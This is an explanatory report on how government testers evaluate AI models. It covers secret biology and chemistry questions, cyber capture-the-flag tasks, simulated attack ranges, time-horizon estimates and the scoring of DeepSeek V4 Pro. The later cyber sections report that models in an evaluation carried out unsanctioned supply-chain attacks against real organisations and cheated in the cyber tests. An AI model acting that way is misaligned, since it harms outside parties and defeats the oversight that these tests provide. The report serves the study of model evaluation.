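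Old software is not always usable, however. The 2017 plan required it to work for only six months after submission. By 2019 NIST had retired algorithms that no longer ran, along with those that needed graphics processors, which it had stopped allowing. When old software still runs, comparing it with newer software can show a clear improvement. Grother's slides include two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and another from 2025 found a strong match. The photographs were the same, so the improvement must have come from the software.

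### What carries over to language models

A tester can keep a copy of an open-weight language model and run it on new tasks years later, much as NIST does with face recognition software. The developer of a closed model may change or withdraw it, and the tester then cannot find out how the old model would have done on a new suite. To compare results across suites, the tester has to run the model on both while it is still available, or keep some anchor tasks that stay the same from one version of the suite to the next. Running a closed model also means sending the tasks to the developer, whereas NIST's photographs never leave its machines.

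NIST's large margin against luck is also hard to reproduce in tests of AI agents. Its face test allows software about 0.1 milliseconds to compare two templates, so one processor core can make ten million comparisons in under 17 minutes. An agent may need hours for a single task, and someone has to write each task first. An agent test may therefore have only 100 tasks, which puts it at the top of the table above, where picking the best of 20 adds 9 points.

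A four-month wait would also be too long for tests before release, because a developer that has just removed a dangerous ability wants the model retested within days. The tester could instead split its suite, using one half for repeated feedback and saving the other for a single test of the final version. With 100 tasks, that would leave 50 for the final score and raise the standard error from 5 percentage points to about 7 for a model that solves half the tasks.

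The Ladder is also useful in tests where a high score means danger. A developer would see only the highest score so far, so it could not tell which version had scored lowest by luck and release that one. But it would also get no confirmation if it had really made its model safer.

In July 2026, NIST opened a programme that applies the hidden-data approach to models that take in both images and text. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests have 641, 3,000 and 10,000 trials. NIST (2026) launched them with results from one model and will at first accept very few others, first come, first served. Its road map sets no minimum interval between submissions. That matters little while so few models take part, but NIST eventually plans to accept a large and growing number.

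## The UK's biology and chemistry questions: a secret suite that models outgrew

UK AISI has only hundreds of biology and chemistry questions, compared with NIST's millions of photographs, because an expert has to write each one. In its first published results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, UK AISI (2024) tested five publicly available language models on more than 600 private questions, and most of the models did about as well as human experts. By December 2025 the best models were doing much better than the biology experts.

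### Writing and marking the questions

The 2024 questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and automating or outsourcing biology. Textbooks contain the answers to the basic biology questions, but the advanced biology and chemistry questions require knowledge of particular papers or laboratory experience. Some questions are written as if by a novice and contain a misconception that the model has to notice, and others as if by an expert with a niche problem.

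*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how UK AISI writes these questions. Writers begin with a risk model, an account of who might cause harm and how. They avoid questions that a simple web search would answer or that probably appear in training data. Models write answers of 100 to 400 words, because in a multiple-choice test they can find the right option by ruling out the others. A marking guide defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. People or models then try the questions, and staff rewrite any that are hard to mark, usually over two or three rounds.

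Experts cannot mark every answer, so another language model marks them by following the guide. In the 2024 tests, it almost never accepted an answer that human markers had rejected, but it often disagreed with them about which answers were partly correct. Its agreement with humans was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 between humans. UK AISI has since improved the model marker. When a new model is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically mark 50 of its answers per question set as a check.

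The experts also answer the questions themselves, and their average score is the baseline for judging models. In 2024 they could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. In three of the four areas, only two or three experts answered each question. UK AISI offered a bonus for each correct answer, but some people typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. That lowers the baseline and makes the models look better by comparison.

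### Passing the experts

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Most had PhDs, but AISI also accepted "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may never have worked in a laboratory.

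In 2022 models scored 40% below the biology experts. A model first beat those experts in early 2024, and the lead has since grown to as much as 60%. These percentages are relative to the experts' score of 38%, since a score 40 points lower would be negative. In absolute terms, the models' biology score rose from about 23% to about 61%. Models are also improving quickly in chemistry.

The biology set is therefore not saturated, but how much higher scores can go depends on how many questions have faulty answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, cites research in which scores on several public biology tests levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because of errors in the tests.

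The models outgrew the comparison with experts, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the baseline. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the biology experts' average as 40–50% in the text and 38% in the caption under the chart. A model that scores 61% would be 60% ahead of a 38% baseline but 22% ahead of a 50% baseline.

UK AISI has also updated, regrouped and expanded its questions over time. It began testing in November 2023, so it must have tested the 2022 models later. If it used the current questions, the results along the trend line would still be comparable.

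### Why beating the experts says little about risk

A low score on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is only weak evidence that it could help someone do harm. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. They would take a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability, and a higher one as a reason for more testing. UK AISI's questions could likewise offer some reassurance while models scored below the experts. Models' scores are now too high for that, but they don't show that the models are dangerous.

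One reason is that answering questions is a small part of laboratory work. Experiments usually fail several times before they work, and a written test leaves that out. UK AISI says knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the support a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory. A model may also beat each biologist on 280 varied questions because it knows something about every subfield, but a weapons project would need deep knowledge of a few.

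The questions are still useful to UK AISI as a quick screen. In October 2024 it set out three tiers of testing. The automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they suggest a relevant gain over the previous best model, testers start slower work, which can include experts probing the model by hand and studies with human volunteers. Screening only requires comparing one model with another, so it doesn't matter that both score higher than the experts.

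Some kinds of contamination also matter less here than in a test of reasoning. A model that answers a question correctly because it memorised the question's source paper could still pass that information to a user, and testers want to know whether it can.

### Harder tests

UK AISI added tests that come closer to measuring whether a model could help somebody in a laboratory. In the long-form tasks, a model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain the marking with the harmless example of making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread through pollen. Experts write a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, and each score includes the requirements of the lower ones. A marking model works up the rubric and stops at the first unmet requirement. It grades each answer ten times, and the median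 is the final score. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail.

The marking model rated 86% of the petunia protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. Human experts checked a small sample of passing protocols from across the models tested and marked down more than 70% of them. Many protocols did not name the specific piece of DNA that would carry the new gene into the plant, which the rubric required, but the marking model often passed them anyway. If the experts had failed 70% of o1-preview's passes, about 26% of its protocols would have counted as feasible. The rubric may have been too strict, and Pencharz and colleagues considered dropping the requirement. Either way, the score depended on this choice, which outsiders could not have known about if the task had been secret.

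Models first produced feasible protocols for UK AISI's tasks in late 2024. UK AISI has since had some protocols tested in a laboratory, which confirmed that they were feasible. The trends report does not give the number tested or explain how UK AISI chose them. To validate the rubric, UK AISI would also have to test protocols that scored below 5 and see whether they fail.

Models have advanced just as fast on troubleshooting questions, which are about experiments that have gone wrong. The experts scored 44% on the biology version, and the best models score almost 90% higher, or about 84%. This newer test is closer to saturation than the general biology questions, with only about 16 points left to gain. In mid-2025, models also surpassed the experts on troubleshooting questions with photographs, such as one of colonies in a petri dish.

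Models have more room to improve at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. In the easy version of the task, the model receives the database keys for the DNA sequences it needs. In the hard version, it has to work out which sequences to fetch. Models can now fetch the sequences, but they still struggle to design a whole plasmid, sometimes because they join the pieces in the wrong order.

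The most direct evidence comes from experiments with people. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The ratio would imply a success rate of about 34% with the model if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, or about 67% if 30% had. The trends report doesn't give the success rates, so readers cannot tell how many people the model helped.

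Having a feasible protocol also doesn't guarantee that someone can carry out the experiment. UK AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But this correlation may arise because the keenest participants both asked more questions and worked harder.

Laboratory trials are hard to make large enough to detect the effects of interest reliably. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial comparing novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. Forecasters expected 27% of the first group and 12% of the second to complete the core tasks, an odds ratio of about 2.7. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting a ratio of 3. It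 would therefore have missed an effect of the expected size more than a quarter of the time. Testers cannot run a trial like this on every new model, so they still need the questions.

### Why some questions can never be published

A tester can often publish a task after retiring it. A programming exercise that every model solves no longer needs to be secret, and the software flaw behind a task may since have been fixed. Laboratory procedures don't go out of date this way, so a question that is too dangerous to publish today will probably still be too dangerous in ten years.

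The marking guides are more dangerous than the questions. A protocol rubric lists what a working procedure needs, so a rubric for a hazardous procedure would give an attacker a checklist. The whole set would also show which steps the government considers the main obstacles. UK AISI has said that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

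UK AISI has good reason to keep hazardous questions secret indefinitely, even once every leading model can answer them. It has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but on one system this took an expert more than seven hours, and a published answer would be easy to find. A model's answer may also be wrong, whereas government experts would have checked the marking guide. These reasons do not apply to questions that a textbook answers.

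### What a tester can disclose instead

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues designed it mainly for AI companies, with advice from 23 experts. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how evaluators wrote and marked it, how they got the best performance from the model, the scores, the comparison with humans and the conclusions. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

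Two of the standard's provisions suit secret tests. First, evaluators should publish at least one question with a sample answer, black out the dangerous parts and state whether the question is typical. The standard's invented example omits the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see what the question requires and how hard it is relative to the others. Second, evaluators who have to withhold something else can show it to an independent body, such as a state tester, which then confirms in the published report that it has seen the material.

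*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist had 23 criteria, counting alternatives such as human and automatic marking as one. At least one report met 16 of them in full or in part, but none gave an example question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as a test of bioweapons knowledge, but readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example would preserve many of the benefits of secrecy, which seems right for a set of 280 questions.

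UK AISI has already disclosed a good deal of what STREAM covers:

| Information | What UK AISI has published about its question sets |
|---|---|
| Number and format | More than 280 open-ended questions per set |
| Marking guides | The general method |
| Example question | None in the trends report, though the petunia task illustrates the protocol tests |
| Agreement between markers | 0.52 in 2024, and 0.75 to 0.90 on a different measure for finished sets |
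| Human comparison | Scores and qualifications, plus time limits and numbers of experts for 2024 |
| Model versions | Colours instead of names in 2024, and overall trends in 2025 |
| Scores that would rule a danger in or out | None in the trends report |

With this information, an outsider can judge whether the method is sensible and notice problems such as the two figures for the biology baseline. They still could not check the answers or run the test, even if the report got full marks on STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM rates only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can score well, and that even a detailed report may not allow anyone to repeat a private test.

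Naming the models would help most, without revealing anything about the questions. Outsiders could then compare UK AISI's results with those of other testers, such as SecureBio, a group outside government whose tests range from general biology to practical troubleshooting. Reed and colleagues give an example of what such a comparison can uncover. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden the improvement.

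Someone outside UK AISI has to read some of the questions to check the answers. If an independent expert with security clearance read 30 randomly chosen questions from a set of 280 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 25 of the 280 were faulty. Finding that expert is difficult because STREAM suggests state testers as the independent body for companies' secret tests, and UK AISI cannot independently check its own test. In 2024 it said it was setting up an external panel to review its publications, but reviewing the questions would need experts with access to them, perhaps from another government's testing body.

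## The UK's cyber tasks: saturation, replacement and keeping the trend line

A better model could still score higher on UK AISI's biology questions, but the institute's cyber tasks began to saturate in the spring of 2026, when two new models solved the longest of them almost every time. The institute has published more about these tasks than about its biology questions, including how it turns scores into a trend line and what its method leaves out.

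### Four levels of difficulty

UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its suite had 95 capture-the-flag tasks by April 2026 and 96 by July. Each requires an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute built the advanced tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These include working out what a program does without its source code, attacking flaws in how software manages memory, breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malware.

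The institute sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. A "technical non-expert" might be a data analyst who knows little about security. An apprentice has worked in the field for one to three years, a practitioner for three to ten, and an expert for at least ten.

In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that the best models succeeded on half of them. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

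Readers can estimate roughly how many expert tasks UK AISI has from the percentages it publishes. In its comparison of four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The institute gives each model five attempts per task at this level, and the smallest number of tasks that produces all four percentages is 21. GPT-5.5 would then have succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. With so few tasks, the standard error could be as high as 10 points, so a lead of three attempts is very weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

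Mythos Preview also scored 73% in one April report and 68.6% in another. UK AISI may have run it again or revised some tasks in between. The difference between the two scores is larger than the gap between the two best models.

### Turning scores into a length of time

Officials want to know how big a job a model can do on its own, and a success rate at "practitioner level" doesn't measure that. UK AISI therefore uses a method from the research non-profit METR to convert its results into a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability.

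UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes how the institute measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Staff first assign a completion time to every task. They timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and rely on experts' guesses for the rest. They then run a model on all the tasks, fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length, and find the length at which the curve passes through 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

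The curve is logistic, so it works with odds instead of percentages. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. At double the length the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, and at four times the length they are even, or 50%. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would then have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. The real slope varies by model, but the 50% horizon is always longer, so readers have to check which one a tester used. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about the 50% figure.

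The sixteen-minute figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite. Models fail at some tasks people do quickly and easily finish others that people find hard. UK AISI chose human time anyway because it considers this a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

### Eight months, then under five

UK AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In December it called that figure an upper bound and reported that the 50% horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

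If the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, compared with 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. But some of the difference may come from the method. The December 2025 chart starts in early 2023 and uses only experts' guesses of how long the tasks take. The February estimate starts almost two years later, and the institute has since described a suite in which it timed people on over a third of the tasks. Separating real acceleration from these changes would require applying one method to both periods.

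The 4.7-month doubling time does hold up in other ways. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. METR wrote its own tasks, so the agreement is some evidence that the trend is not specific to UK AISI's secret tasks. But both organisations convert human time into horizons in much the same way, so their estimates could share the same errors.

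### Running out of long tasks

Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the testers lifted a limit on how much text it could process.

A perfect record on six tasks doesn't show the limit of a model's ability. A model that can solve 80% of all possible tasks of that length, and always fails on the other 20%, would still solve all six in a random sample about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). With six successes out of six, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model would solve more than about 61% of similar tasks. The institute also timed few people on these six tasks, so the estimates of the tasks' lengths are among the least certain in the suite.

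The February trend implied that the suite would not saturate soon. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 12 hours from there is a 45-fold increase, or about 5.5 doublings, which would take 26 months at the February rate of 4.7 months per doubling, or 44 months at eight months per doubling. Even the faster rate put a 12-hour horizon in late 2027. UK AISI reported that models were solving the 12-hour task in May 2026.

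That comparison exaggerates the surprise a little. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model at cyber tasks when it appeared, so the true starting point was higher. Solving six long tasks also doesn't establish an 80% horizon of 12 hours, because the curve counts failures on shorter tasks too. Mythos Preview failed about three in ten attempts at expert tasks, even with a generous allowance, but none of its attempts at the longest tasks. Some tasks apparently take people a long time because they are laborious, which doesn't hinder a model, while others are shorter but need a rare insight. The suite therefore had no longer tasks left to test the model with, though some of its shorter ones were still hard.

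UK AISI doesn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its task suite can't settle this because the longest tasks no longer separate the best models, and the suite lacks longer ones that would show where those models start to fail.

### What the token cap hides

When UK AISI estimates time horizons, it stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It tested early models with that limit, so it must test later ones the same way to keep their horizons in the same series. In May the institute added that, without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

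The cap doesn't save much money. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by UK AISI and Irregular, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at all 96 tasks would cost $4,800 per model.

That study also found that the token cap had started to matter more. Older models got stuck early, so extra tokens added little. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. Their success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the testers doubled the tokens, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

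UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports a time horizon for the best current models of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The token cap also distorts the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models from the past year, the fitted line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

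The cap affects long tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. An agent that fails a long task under the cap may only have run out of tokens. The relationship between time and tokens is loose, though, as Mythos Preview finished tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens.

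The 14-hour figure also needs care because it is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on extending the curve past the last data point. It also seems to conflict with the institute's statement in May that horizons without the cap were impossible to calculate. The summer estimate still had a limit of 50 million tokens, and it used a "penalised" fit, a statistical method that pulls a curve back from extreme shapes when the data cannot rule them out. With so few failures to fit, the penalty must partly determine the estimate.

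Even a fixed number of tokens does not hold effort constant. In 2025 UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to solve a quarter of the tasks in a practice set. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens in the better scaffold would achieve as much as about 19 million in the other. The institute measures its horizons with a simple scaffold, which keeps them comparable but understates what a determined attacker could get out of the same model.

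UK AISI handles this by testing each model at several token limits and reporting how its score rises. Readers can then follow the old series at 2.5 million tokens and see current performance at 50 million or more. This works only for models that the institute can still run. It tested everything from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus on the easier tasks with the low limit.

### Seventy tasks that stay the same

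Changing the suite breaks the trend line in another way. If a tester adds 26 hard tasks to 70 existing ones, every model's average falls, and a new model's score on 96 tasks can't be compared directly with an old model's score on 70. Testers can avoid this by comparing models only on the anchor tasks.

UK AISI does this with 70 of its 96 tasks, as it explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Of the 70, 18 are at non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert. Each model gets five attempts per task and the usual 2.5 million tokens.

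The institute used the anchors to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well at every difficulty level as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Of the 70 anchor tasks, 43 come from the two lower difficulty levels, and The Decoder reports that leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. If two models both solve those 43 and one leads by 20 points on the other 27, its lead in the overall average is under 8 points. Only eight anchors are at expert level, where the best models still differ. If the full suite has 21 expert tasks, half of the 26 tasks outside the anchor set are at that level. The anchor average therefore understates the difference between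 strong and very strong models, which could make the gap between open and closed models seem smaller.

UK AISI partly checked for this by repeating the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This supports the estimate of the gap in months, but the problem remains for the best closed models, which are now too strong for most of the anchors.

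Anchors are also the tasks most likely to have leaked, since more models have attempted them over a longer period. A leak would raise newer models' scores on the tasks used to compare them with older ones. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, February 2025) describes a move away from adapting public capture-the-flag exercises, whose solutions people often post online. If any of the 70 anchors began as such exercises, secrecy protects only the changes the institute made to them.

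### Simulated networks

Ghanem gave other reasons for the move. Capture-the-flag exercises are unrealistic and limited in complexity, and they rarely include the monitoring that defenders use. A real attacker must chain many steps together across several machines. UK AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent attempts an entire attack.

One early range had nine flags along the attack path. In 2025 the institute tested models on each of the first three flags separately. The models increasingly solved the easiest but seldom the other two. The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to find weak points, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The attack has 32 steps,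 and UK AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

A range is a single very long task, so a pass-or-fail score wouldn't distinguish between models that all fail it. UK AISI instead counts the steps an agent completes and averages the count over several attempts, usually ten. It could therefore rank models on The Last Ones before any of them finished the range.

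Step counts also have weaknesses. The steps come in sequence, so an agent that gets stuck on step 12 never shows whether it could have done step 20. The steps vary in difficulty, so going from 11 to 16 may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from 16 to 22. UK AISI adds that the count isn't enough to determine why an agent stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The institute doesn't calculate time horizons from the ranges, because two tasks are too few to fit a curve.

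### The first complete attacks

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts later that month.

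The token budget affected scores on the ranges too. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the cap in its horizon tests, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Scores were still rising at 100 million.

Neither model could complete Cooling Tower in April. Both got stuck on the ordinary computers that an attacker must get through before reaching the control system, so their failure was not evidence that they were bad at attacking industrial equipment. An outsider who saw only a score of zero on an "industrial" test could easily have concluded that they were.

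In May, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first model to solve both. The earlier checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The first solve of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The institute concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates, which is a problem for a trend line that plots each model once, by release date.

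### One range, two governments

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. They published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing its parameters. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

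| Model | When UK AISI or CAISI reported it | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 | About 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, and without its one complete attack it would have averaged less. Its other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps. Which model was stronger depends on whether a government worries more about the typical attempt or the best one. The best attempt matters more if an attacker can run ten at once, because only one has to succeed.

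The table also shows that The Last Ones is nearing saturation. The best average rose from 22 steps in April to 28.5 in July, which leaves 3.5 steps for measuring further improvement. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range.

The two governments ran only a few tests on Kimi K3, which CAISI attributes to the model's hosting setup. UK AISI had said it would test the model on its usual basis once the parameters were public. The other main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

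The models rank in the same order on ExploitBench, the public benchmark, as on the government-only range. Anyone can repeat the ExploitBench tests, which makes the range results easier to believe. Both tests measure the models' ability rather than what the public could get from the products, because the testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

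A joint test also provides some of the outside check that UK AISI's biology questions lack. Neither body has said whether CAISI's staff examined the design of The Last Ones or simply used it. But when two governments report results from the same range, they can compare them without having to work out how their separate secret tests relate.

### Adding defenders

No one defends The Last Ones, so an agent can set off any alarm without consequences, and its designers deliberately included a workable path to the database. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it a way in, but that finding doesn't extend to a bank with a security team.

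Ghanem's talk in early 2025 described ranges with defensive tools, but neither of the two ranges UK AISI used in spring 2026 had them. In April the institute wrote that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It plans ranges with active monitoring, intrusion-detection software on individual machines, and responses to attacks in progress. In May it added that it would build new ranges and upgrade the existing ones.

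Upgrading an existing range would create the same problem as adding tasks to the suite. If a model averages 28 steps on The Last Ones today and its successor averages 15 on a defended version, the drop could come entirely from the defences. To compare the scores, UK AISI would need to run at least some models on both versions. It could also leave The Last Ones unchanged as an anchor, but a range that the best models nearly always finish would be useful only for comparing weaker ones.

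Another option is to stop building targets and use real ones. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how, in July 2026, the institute's engineers had models look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems. Irregular, which helped to build the advanced tasks, has gone further with FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 20 of the firm's 22 "Atomic" challenges at least once. On FrontierCyber, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest, called Elite.

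Tests on real targets are much less likely to saturate, but they make it hard to compare models over time. Owners normally fix a flaw once they hear about it, so the next model faces a different system. A tester could keep a copy of the vulnerable version, but a later model's training data may include information about the flaw.

### What UK AISI tested on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A network with no defenders is a weak test of whether a model can do this.

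The test that UK AISI published on 28 September instead measured how often the model attacks when nobody has told it to. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will install.

Such a result cannot go on the same chart as the time horizons, because a model's hacking skill does not determine whether it stays within its instructions. The list of posts on UK AISI's blog up to 26 October includes no time horizon for Astra.

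The new test followed an incident in a routine cyber evaluation, in which UK AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI explained that its testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, as was standard in its cyber testing, to see the most a model could do. In October it identified Mythos 5 as the model behind an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in that incident, having already announced changes to the security of its evaluations. It had separately reported in July that models cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations.

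Safer testing may make the trend line less continuous. Agents with internet access could download tools and read documentation, and an agent without it may solve fewer tasks for that reason alone. If the new rules restrict access, UK AISI will have to rerun the older models under them or mark a break in the trend line where the rules changed.

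## The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro: public scores against held-out scores

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together but DeepSeek V4 Pro separately, and they disagree about how far V4 Pro trails the best closed models. DeepSeek released the open-weight model in April 2026. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI added that DeepSeek's own figures would put the gap at about two months.

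Two of CAISI's nine tests were held out, and V4 Pro fell well behind on both. This could be because public test material had leaked into its training data, but other explanations fit the detailed scores at least as well.

The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's results, in which V4 Pro does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. DeepSeek claimed less in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which put the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier and said its agent skills approached those of Opus 4.5, then five months old. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 measures for which the report gives both scores. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, thought DeepSeek's estimate broadly fitted others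 that gave the United States a lead of about seven months. The disagreement is therefore between DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and CAISI's of eight.

### Nine tests in five subjects

CAISI published these scores for V4 Pro and three American models:

| Test | Subject | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | −14 |
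| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | −16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | −5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% | −17 |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | −1 |
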